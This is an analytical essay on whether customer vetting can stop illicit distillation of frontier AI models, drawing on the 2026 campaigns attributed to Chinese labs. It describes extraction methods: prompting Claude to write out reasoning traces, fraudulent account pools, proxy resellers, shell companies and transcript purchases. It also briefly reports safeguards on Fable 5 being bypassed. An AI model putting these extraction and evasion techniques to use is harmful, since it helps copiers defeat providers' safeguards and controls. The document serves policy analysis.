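# Vetted customers as a route for distilling frontier AI models

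## Distillation, and who is allowed to use the strongest models

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It lets a developer reproduce abilities for a fraction of what they cost to create. AI companies routinely distil their own models but object when rivals distil them without permission, and they have responded partly by checking who their customers are. In 2026 some of the strongest models went only to short lists of approved organisations, mainly because the companies and the US government feared the models would be used for hacking. Distillation happens after a customer has passed the identity check and gained access, on the customer's own computers and with text the customer has paid for.

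### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To distil a teacher, a developer sends it many requests, keeps the responses, and trains the student on them by supervised fine-tuning. This means showing the student a request and changing its parameters a little so that the teacher's response becomes more probable. For a request x and a response made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the developer tries to make this quantity small:

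L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's response, given the request and the tokens before it. The formula doesn't include the teacher's parameters, so the developer needs only text, which every customer receives.

Suppose the request is for a function that returns the length of the longest run of identical characters in a string, so that "aabbbc" gives 3. The teacher first works through the problem, using one counter for the current run and another for the longest run so far. As it moves along the string, the current count grows by one when a character repeats and resets to one when the character changes. An empty string must give zero. The teacher then writes the code. To make a training pair, the developer stores the problem as the input and the worked solution, including the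 code, as the target. One pair teaches the student very little, so the developer collects many, covering whatever the student should be able to do.

The reasoning trace is the text the teacher writes as it works towards the answer. The student learns more from the trace than from the answer alone. If the target were only "3", the student would have one token to learn from, and many wrong methods also produce 3 here, such as counting the different letters in "aabbbc". When the trace is the target, the student practises predicting each step from the ones before it, including the easily forgotten check for an empty string.

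Providers often hide or summarise these reasoning traces, but people who want to copy a model work to get them anyway. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic described how a Chinese competitor prompted Claude models to imagine the reasoning behind an answer they had already completed and write it out step by step. Distillation can also use outputs other than solutions. Anthropic found competitors using Claude to grade other answers and collecting tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its better attempts.

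### Permission, and the contract ban

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, noting that AI companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Distillation becomes illicit when the owner of the teacher model has not agreed to it, and the main providers refuse that agreement in their contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service "to train competing AI models" without its express approval. OpenAI's services agreement bars business customers from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with certain exceptions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* similarly prohibit developing competing models.

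All of these bans target competition, so training on outputs can be allowed. OpenAI's *Business terms* permit customers to use outputs to train classifiers, which sort data into categories, as long as they do not distribute the classifiers to others. Customers may also use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. A bank that wants a small model to sort complaint letters and a laboratory that wants a rival chatbot might both collect outputs in bulk, but whether the contract allows their use of the outputs depends on what they build.

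The terms that contain the ban also give a customer that complies with them ownership of the outputs, which count as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the ban, and it can ask customers to help it verify who they are and how they use the service. Its claim to damages looks weaker. As far as the law allows, the standard terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the previous twelve months' fees, except for the duty to cover certain third-party claims. On a plain reading, a customer that bought a million dollars' worth of outputs in a year and trained a rival model on them would owe Anthropic about a million dollars at most. A large customer may have negotiated different terms, a court might not enforce the cap against deliberate wrongdoing, and Anthropic could still seek an injunction.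 Even so, the contract does little to deter a well-funded copier, which gives the provider more reason to be careful about whom it accepts as a customer.

### What providers check at each level of access

Self-service accounts, which anybody in a supported country can open online, get the lightest checks. OpenAI tells ordinary users in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it "occasionally" needs more information, such as a copy of a government ID. Anthropic likewise asks only in some cases, such as when a user wants certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. A self-service customer may therefore have shown the provider little more than an email address and a working payment card. The provider does not ordinarily know who employs the customer or what the customer wants the text for.

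A verified organisation has shown considerably more. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, its registered or operating address, a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant is authorised to apply. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.) OpenAI may check these against official records and screen the business for risk. To identify an individual, it asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Approval for one product does not necessarily give access to another.

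OpenAI also asks for accurate information about the organisation's "activities or intended use", but the applicant supplies that answer, and tax records cannot confirm it. They can show that a company exists and pays its taxes, but not that it is the software consultancy it claims to be.

Anthropic introduced a comparable procedure in 2026, which the verification company Persona runs. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a legal name, an address and a business registration number for organisations, plus a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie for the person who applies. Anthropic promises to use the data only "to confirm who you are" and to meet its legal and safety obligations. This promise is sensible for privacy, but the check can also do little more than confirm identity.

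A separate rule deals with ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners from places where it does not sell its products, including China, regardless of where the companies operate. This includes any firm that such owners hold more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives distillation as one of several reasons for the rule, which makes it the customer rule most clearly connected to copying. The rule prevents companies from using foreign subsidiaries to get around the regional ban. Anthropic's list of what organisations must supply for verification does not include ownership records, though a registration number can lead to them in countries with a public register of owners. The rule also does not exclude a firm with no Chinese shareholders, regardless of who its clients are.

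An enterprise contract gives the provider a known company that is responsible for everything that happens under its account. The customer has often prepaid or committed to a budget, and the provider usually has an employee who knows the account. But most of the people sending requests are strangers to the provider, which has checked the company that signed and leaves it to that company to check everybody else. Anthropic's terms let a customer build the model into products for its own users, and a large company's account, or tenant, may include thousands of employees, contractors and software keys.

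Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, in which case the cloud company opens the account and sends the bill. Anthropic probably does not already have these customers' identity and traffic in usable form, judging by the extra steps in its *Cyber Verification Program*, a scheme for security professionals who need Claude with fewer restrictions. Applicants who use a cloud platform must link their cloud account to an Anthropic one and run a command proving that they administer it. On Google's Agent Platform, they must also switch on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

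The most restrictive form of access is release to a short list, where the provider, sometimes with a government, chooses each customer. These customers undergo the closest vetting, and there were several such releases in 2026.

### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to sell it generally. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to a group of named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Including Google makes sense for that purpose, since it maintains a browser and a mobile operating system that much of the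 world relies on. But it would make little sense if the list were meant to prevent distillation, because Google also develops Gemini, which competes directly with Claude.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations for its own two-tier system.

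A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both were offline within days. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put them under export controls that covered every location outside the United States and, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), all foreign persons. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, as Sobhan noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

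The order named only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everybody because, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Nationality is easier to check than intent, since a passport settles it. An organisation's verified account does not show who is using it at a given moment, let alone what that person intends to do with the answer.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for US organisations that the government had approved. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

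OpenAI also restricted access to a model, for a shorter time. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it said that the government had requested this and that OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become the norm. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that there were roughly 20 of these customers, none of whom OpenAI named. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, wrote that they got the model through Amazon's Bedrock, so a cloud platform may have stood between developer and customer even here. The public got access on 9 July, after the government approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

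Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to O'Brien's news agency that officials were deciding "company by company" without any law or process. She was objecting to unaccountable power, but her point also matters for vetting. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot know what a customer had to show to get approval, so they cannot judge how far to trust it.

The government continued to help choose customers after the June restrictions ended. Constantin wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes. He relied on a CNBC report that cited two unnamed sources. The White House described participation as voluntary.

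Anthropic meanwhile let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. From August, enterprise customers could use it to scan their code through a security product that returns findings and suggested patches. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific result and cannot prompt the model themselves. On 6 October, it opened its Mythos models to qualifying security professionals through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which the Glasswing members were to join.

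That programme checks much more than identity. Anthropic asks every applicant to describe its security work and how it will use Claude, then sorts approved customers into tiers. The lowest tier, for defensive work, is open to individuals and has no limit on users by default. Companies that test systems by attacking them can have up to 75 approved users, and must attest that they carry out background checks and replace their software keys at least every seven days. The highest tier allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. If a company uses an outside firm for offensive testing, that firm should apply itself. Customers can use their access only on their own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Anthropic generally requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse.

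This is purpose-based vetting, in which access depends on what the customer will do, and it is stricter about contractors and stolen keys than any ordinary business account. But the purpose it examines is hacking. Anthropic retains the data to look for cyber misuse, and the activities it specifically forbids in every tier include extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference. The ban on training a competing model is still in the general terms. A testing firm could meet every condition, do exactly the work it described, and keep a copy of everything the model wrote. Its registration number would be genuine and its staff would have clean records whether it deleted that copy, trained a model on it or sold it to someone who did. The provider therefore could not infer from those checks how the firm would later use the copy.

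## The case for identity checks

Identity checks can make distillation harder even if they reveal nothing about a customer's plans. Much of the copying that Anthropic and the US government described in 2026 used accounts with false names or stolen credentials, and a provider that verified its customers would have rejected many of them. Supporters also argue that verification helps a provider see when several accounts have the same owner and identifies someone the provider can sue, report or cut off.

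Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's automated filters could not reliably tell which the researchers intended, and the company concluded that safe access to such abilities requires "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", together with enough retained data to notice misuse. Distillation is similarly hard to detect, because a request for a worked coding problem looks the same whether the customer needs the code or wants a training example. The provider therefore has reason to check the customer's identity.

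### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Together the companies made over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its response. MiniMax made over 13 million, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

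The people who set up these accounts most often exploited Anthropic's arrangements for educational users, security researchers and startups. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for all three. Such arrangements usually give applicants easier or cheaper access because of who they claim to be, so checking the claim is an obvious remedy.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

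| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

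These totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February figure. Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying since then, so it is unclear how much the copying itself grew. The increase came after Anthropic had tightened verification for some accounts, but this is weak evidence against identity checks because ordinary self-service accounts still faced only the lightest checks.

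Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba saved the results as training data for its Qwen models. The first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes. None of these would satisfy a provider that asked for a company registration or a government ID, so the campaign is the best single example for supporters of verification.

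Moonshot and DeepSeek collected some of their training data by secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and saving exchanges. They passed off Claude's responses as the work of their own models. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic sells Claude in both countries, so checking location alone would have let these accounts through, but checking which companies were behind them might have stopped them.

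Zhipu's campaign offers some evidence that copiers respond to obstacles. Zhipu tried to extract hacking abilities from Claude Fable 5 but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Identity checks at a single provider could easily have the same effect, protecting some models while diverting copiers to others.

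On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said distillation was the core of the companies' model development.

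According to the agencies, the companies sent some requests straight to a provider's API and others through cloud platforms or through aggregators, which offer many companies' models over one connection and automatically obscure information about the user. The companies also used proxy services, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' systems automatically switched to another. Verification would therefore work much better if cloud platforms and aggregators checked their customers as carefully as the provider did.

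The agencies' main advice concerns what an account does after it opens. They put three measures first. AI companies should detect abnormal behaviour, such as a new account that immediately uses as much as it can, and subtly alter responses to suspected copiers so that the outputs are less useful as training data. Providers, cloud platforms and aggregators should also share intelligence. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies recommended access controls and rate limits as well, but identity checks were not among the first three measures.

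### Linking accounts and making bans last

A ban achieves little if the banned customer can quickly open another account. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. In May 2026 Anthropic also banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

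Providers already try to link accounts without seeing identity documents. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. Verified identities would give it more evidence. They might show, for example, that two accounts with different cards and email addresses belong to companies with the same director or registered office.

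Verification would also make lost accounts harder to replace. If a provider applied OpenAI's limit of one verification per person to every account, an operator who lost 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 more people with suitable documents. A provider that found one such operator might expose several copiers, because copiers often use the same one. For example, some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

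However, operators can pay to get past the checks. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described a supply chain of intermediaries who help Chinese customers get past phone, card and identity checks, including live biometric ones. Some use forged documents, and others recruit real people to complete the verification. Using a recruited person also makes it harder for the provider to link the account to the copier, because the two have no apparent connection. Verification still raises the copier's costs, since recruiting people costs more than making up email addresses. The added cost is highest for a copier who needs thousands of small accounts. One who needs only a few large accounts can afford to spend much more on each.

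### Consequences for a named customer

An anonymous customer risks losing their account and its remaining balance. A verified company can also lose its reputation and its access to a model its products depend on, and the provider knows whom to sue. These threats can deter copying even if the provider's standard contract limits the damages it could recover.

In 2026 the US government tried to impose consequences on the companies it accused. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued memorandum NSTM-4, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that he warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out guardrails. According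 to the trade magazine Security Management, the memo promised to tell AI companies about foreign attempts, help them coordinate against those attempts and work with them on best practices. A summary by Fudan University in Shanghai adds that the administration would explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, welcomed the commitment but doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

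The accusations then became more specific. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* describes a State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). If the accusation is right, Moonshot must have worked quickly, because Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than four weeks in total by then.

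The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) wrote in late July in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The bill would create a public list of companies that carry out distillation attacks. Critics objected that its definition of distillation depends too heavily on breaches of terms of service, private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. They also feared that the government would list companies based on AI providers' disclosures, without independent evidence. They wanted a public summary of the evidence for each accusation and a definition limited to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

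That narrower definition would make the law more predictable, but it would not cover a customer who passed an identity check honestly and then trained a rival model on the outputs. The provider would know who was responsible but would still have to rely on its contract.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the government should pass it and sanction the laboratories involved. A more modest bipartisan bill, proposed in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help develop guidance against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

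The government can already punish foreign companies through the Entity List. Once the Commerce Department puts a company on this list, exporters need a licence to send it controlled technology. In June an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported. By mid-October the government had still not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. (Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.)

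The United States did penalize Alibaba in 2026, but under other rules. In June the government added the company to a list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, 2026). On 24 November the Commerce Department put Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List because it suspected that advanced AI chips were being diverted to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). That month the department also issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, which *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions among the government's efforts to close leaks.

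These restrictions may slow Chinese developers considerably. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing access. That forecast depends on computing power, not on whether Moonshot can still reach Claude. The threat of punishment for distillation does not seem to have deterred companies. In mid-November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described distillation in China as becoming more widespread.

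Identity checks are more likely to deter a consultancy in Singapore or Texas that has honest clients, and perhaps a product built on Claude, than the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic already refuses to serve. Those laboratories have no legitimate accounts to lose, and Anthropic's two disclosures describe bans and blocked requests but no lawsuits. Anthropic also named them from how their accounts behaved, without having verified them as customers. The consultancy has a good deal to lose if a provider can tie its name to the resale of outputs, but this will deter it only if it believes the provider would notice.

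### How far the record can be trusted

The accusations come from American companies and agencies that have a stake in the issue. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accused, supports restrictions on chip exports and has argued that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its totals.

Anthropic's attributions still have some support. For the February campaigns, it compared internet addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata, and some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

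The government advisory is not fully independent confirmation, because the agencies drew partly on earlier industry disclosures. SecureWorld's account of the advisory includes a detail Anthropic had published in February, that MiniMax redirected its copying to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. SecureWorld also noted that the agencies offered no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

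Some of the agencies' details are puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI lets anyone download that model and run it on their own computers, so no identity check could have prevented Moonshot from using it.

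Much less is on record from the other side. Anthropic's September report includes no response from the laboratories it accuses of distillation. Alibaba has publicly disputed an American accusation, but that accusation was about chips rather than distillation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, Alibaba insisted that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and said it would fight the listing. In late July the Chinese state newspaper China Daily responded to the prospect of sanctions with *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Neither an objection to sanctions nor a company's silence settles whether the companies copied American models.

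Even if every attribution is correct, the known campaigns may not be typical of illicit distillation. Anthropic defines it as a covert, industrial-scale campaign, "typically enabled by fraud", and searches for it partly by looking for accounts that belong to proxy networks. Both the definition and the search method make Anthropic more likely to find fraudulent accounts. Hansen describes distillation itself as a process that uses false accounts, which excludes copying by a verified customer. A company that sends ordinary-looking requests from its own offices and trains a model on the answers would raise less suspicion, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such copying is rare.

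There is also evidence of other routes. Some of the stolen API keys belonged to legitimate companies, so requests made with them would have appeared to come from customers that an identity check had approved. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic's September report gives no totals for either, and it does not divide the 190 million exchanges between fake accounts and stolen keys. Fraud was clearly a common route for the Chinese laboratories and may have been the main one, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how much copying better checks would have prevented.

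Perhaps the best evidence for vetting comes from the models with the fewest customers. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 during the months when seven laboratories were copying its generally available models. A proxy service could not just open thousands of Mythos accounts. But vetting may not have kept out all unapproved users, since in April Anthropic was investigating claims that some had gained access to Mythos, according to Security Management. Anthropic might also fail to recognise distillation by an approved customer.

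Anthropic often checks the identity of ordinary account holders only after its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check. This approach spares most honest customers from sending in a passport, but a copier whose requests look ordinary may never be checked. If a suspected copier passes, Anthropic still has to work out whether the conduct was innocent.

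## The case that vetted customers can still supply training data

A company can pass an identity check honestly and still become a source of training data for a rival's model. It may train the model itself. Its contractors, or the businesses that carry its requests, may keep copies of the responses. A thief may use its credentials. The argument that identity checks cannot prevent this runs as follows:

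1. An identity check establishes who a customer is at the time of the check.
2. Permitted use of a strong model already gives a customer large volumes of high-quality output.
3. Training takes place out of the provider's sight.
4. So a customer can pass the check, and its outputs can still train a rival model.

Premise 1 is nearly certain because the checks rely on documents that describe the applicant on the day it applies. A company verified in March can hire a new contractor in May, change owners in July and lose a software key in September. If the provider repeated the check every month, it could catch the change of ownership but would still miss the new contractor and the lost key.

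Premise 3 is nearly certain for any service that returns the model's own text, because training on a copy of that text leaves no trace on the provider's systems. The exception is a product that withholds most of the text from the customer, such as Anthropic's code scanner built on Mythos 5.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how much output customers receive and how useful it is. According to Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, when a developer uses Claude as a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself, the record is useful because it contains long chains of reasoning, real engineering decisions, the surrounding code and results that a person has checked. A copier who invents coding problems has to check each answer separately. Developers at an honest company already do this checking as part of their work, by keeping only the code that runs.

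Some of the accused Chinese laboratories worked hard to get requests of this kind. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek looked for users who reached its models through coding tools and relayed some of their requests to Claude. Xiaomi saved whole sessions from its own users, replayed them through Claude, and had Claude reconstruct the programming environments those users had worked in. Both companies could have written artificial requests without exposing their customers' data. Anthropic also found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it learned from contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a provider can't protect an ability just by making sure its customers rarely ask about it.

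The main evidence against premise 2 is that customers no longer receive the most useful text. OpenAI shows users of its API only a summary of the model's reasoning. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how OpenAI tested the effect of this by training two copies of the same student model. One learned from exact reasoning traces and the other from the summaries and final answers that users see. The student trained on the traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. A vetted customer therefore gets weaker training data than the provider has. But the comparison doesn't show that summaries and answers are useless to a copier, who may otherwise have no teacher.

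The conclusion is only that copying through vetted customers is possible. Supporters of identity checks can accept this and reply that checks still stop most copiers. The case against relying on identity checks therefore depends on the stronger claim that vetted customers supply enough output to matter, or would if fake accounts stopped working.

Fake accounts may already yield less training data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had reduced the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A copier who loses that much has a reason to seek outputs from accounts the provider trusts. The companies named by the NSA, CISA and FBI already switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. It is less clear how many trusted accounts they could use.

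### Customers that train their own models

The simplest case is a customer that buys access to a strong model and also develops its own. The best public evidence that American companies train on each other's outputs is Elon Musk's 2026 testimony in a California federal court, where he was suing OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. When the lawyer suggested that this meant yes, Musk replied "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own*.

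Musk's admission is strong evidence about xAI, because he was under oath and the answer could hurt his own company. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, so the admission raised the prospect of a contract claim or a ban, as Particle.news' *Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models to Train Grok in Court* pointed out. His remark about other companies is weaker evidence, because it made xAI's conduct look normal and he had no obvious way of knowing what every competitor did. However, tech workers already widely assumed that American laboratories distil each other's models to avoid falling behind, according to *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*.

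How much xAI copied is unclear. Musk defined distillation broadly, as using one AI model to train another. TechRound, citing Reuters, wrote that he later told the court it was standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI". Validating a model might mean comparing its answers with a competitor's, which is different from training on the competitor's answers.

The reported exchange also doesn't establish how xAI got the outputs. It may have used a verified business account, ordinary subscriptions, or conversations that other people had posted online. The testimony therefore shows that a well-known American company that could easily have proved its identity trained partly on a competitor's model, but it is an inference that the company did so as a vetted customer.

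In a case like this, an identity check does reveal something about intent. If the applicant is xAI, OpenAI knows that it makes a competing chatbot and could refuse it, limit its use or watch it more closely. Many desirable customers also train models, though, including Google and Microsoft, which both received Claude Mythos Preview. There is no evidence that either trained on its outputs, but excluding every company with a reason to do so would have meant leaving out some of the defenders Anthropic most wanted to help.

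A provider has to trust such customers to keep their use of its model separate from the training of their own, and that separation can fail without anyone planning it. Suppose a software company uses Claude to review code and saves the transcripts so that its engineers can investigate mistakes. A year later, another team starts training a coding model and needs examples. The transcripts are already on the company's servers and concern its own code, and the team may not know whether the contract with Anthropic allows this use. Nobody at the company intended to distil Claude when Anthropic approved it as a customer, so even a very thorough interview would not have revealed any such plan.

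This example is hypothetical, and a well-run legal department might prevent it. But it shows a limit of any check made only at the start, including one that asks about purpose, because the company would have answered truthfully and later done something else.

### Front companies

A laboratory that a provider refuses to serve can set up another company to get access. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had built a proxy service through a shell company that has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose its owner. The service sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax created the service to collect users' exchanges with American models as training data.

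The evidence about MiniMax's purpose is circumstantial. A Chinese reseller might specialise in American models because its users can't buy them directly. It is harder to explain why MiniMax would hide its connection to the business and leave its own products out of the catalogue, especially since Anthropic had already caught it copying Claude on a large scale. MiniMax most likely wanted training data, though it could also have wanted revenue or information about what developers use its competitors' models for.

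Anthropic does not say whether the shell company passed an identity check. It may have bought access through pools of fake accounts, as other proxy services do. The case shows that a laboratory was willing to hide behind a separate company, but whether such a company could become a vetted customer has to be inferred. The usual requirements would not be hard to meet, since a shell company's registration papers are genuine.

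A check on ownership is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic's rules exclude any company that MiniMax controls, wherever it operates, and a provider that required each applicant to show who ultimately owns it might find the connection. MiniMax could instead pay an independent consultancy in a permitted country to use Claude and deliver the transcripts. The consultancy's records would all be genuine, and its client would not appear in any that a provider checks.

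A copier that runs a proxy service also gets varied requests at little or no cost, because the users ask about their own work and pay for the answers. Anthropic lists highly repetitive requests, concentrated on a few abilities, among the hallmarks of distillation. Hundreds of unrelated developers would not ordinarily produce that pattern. Anthropic might still recognise the service as an unauthorised reseller from how its accounts behave, but that behaviour would not reveal who was keeping the transcripts.

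### Intermediaries that keep the transcripts

Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had obtained some of Claude's outputs by buying transcripts from data vendors. People had used Claude through intermediaries, such as applications or routing services, which pass users' requests to a choice of models. The intermediaries recorded the exchanges and sold them, and SenseTime added them to its training data.

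The users in this chain may be honest people who wanted help with a task and had no reason to think about where the text went next. Anthropic reports that the operators of proxy services often save exchanges without their users' knowledge or consent. An identity check would have confirmed that the users were real people with real work to do. SenseTime would not have faced a check for this part of its data, because it bought the data from vendors.

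The purchase therefore supports the argument better than any other documented case, although Anthropic left out details that would show how much it matters: the number of transcripts, the names of the intermediaries, and whether any of them held verified accounts. Stricter checks would have cut off SenseTime's supply if all the intermediaries ran on fake accounts, but would have made no difference if some were ordinary software companies with contracts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls the purchase of other people's conversations an "elusive vector", unlike direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop.

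Other evidence of a market in such transcripts is mostly indirect. Qian studied the Chinese proxy services known as transfer stations, which sell access to Claude at 70–90% below the official price. Several Chinese developers had said that the resale business exists mainly to attract users and that the real profit comes from the users' logs. Qian could not verify that operators were systematically collecting and selling the logs, or who was buying them. Anthropic later identified a buyer in its account of SenseTime, but Anthropic has an interest in the matter.

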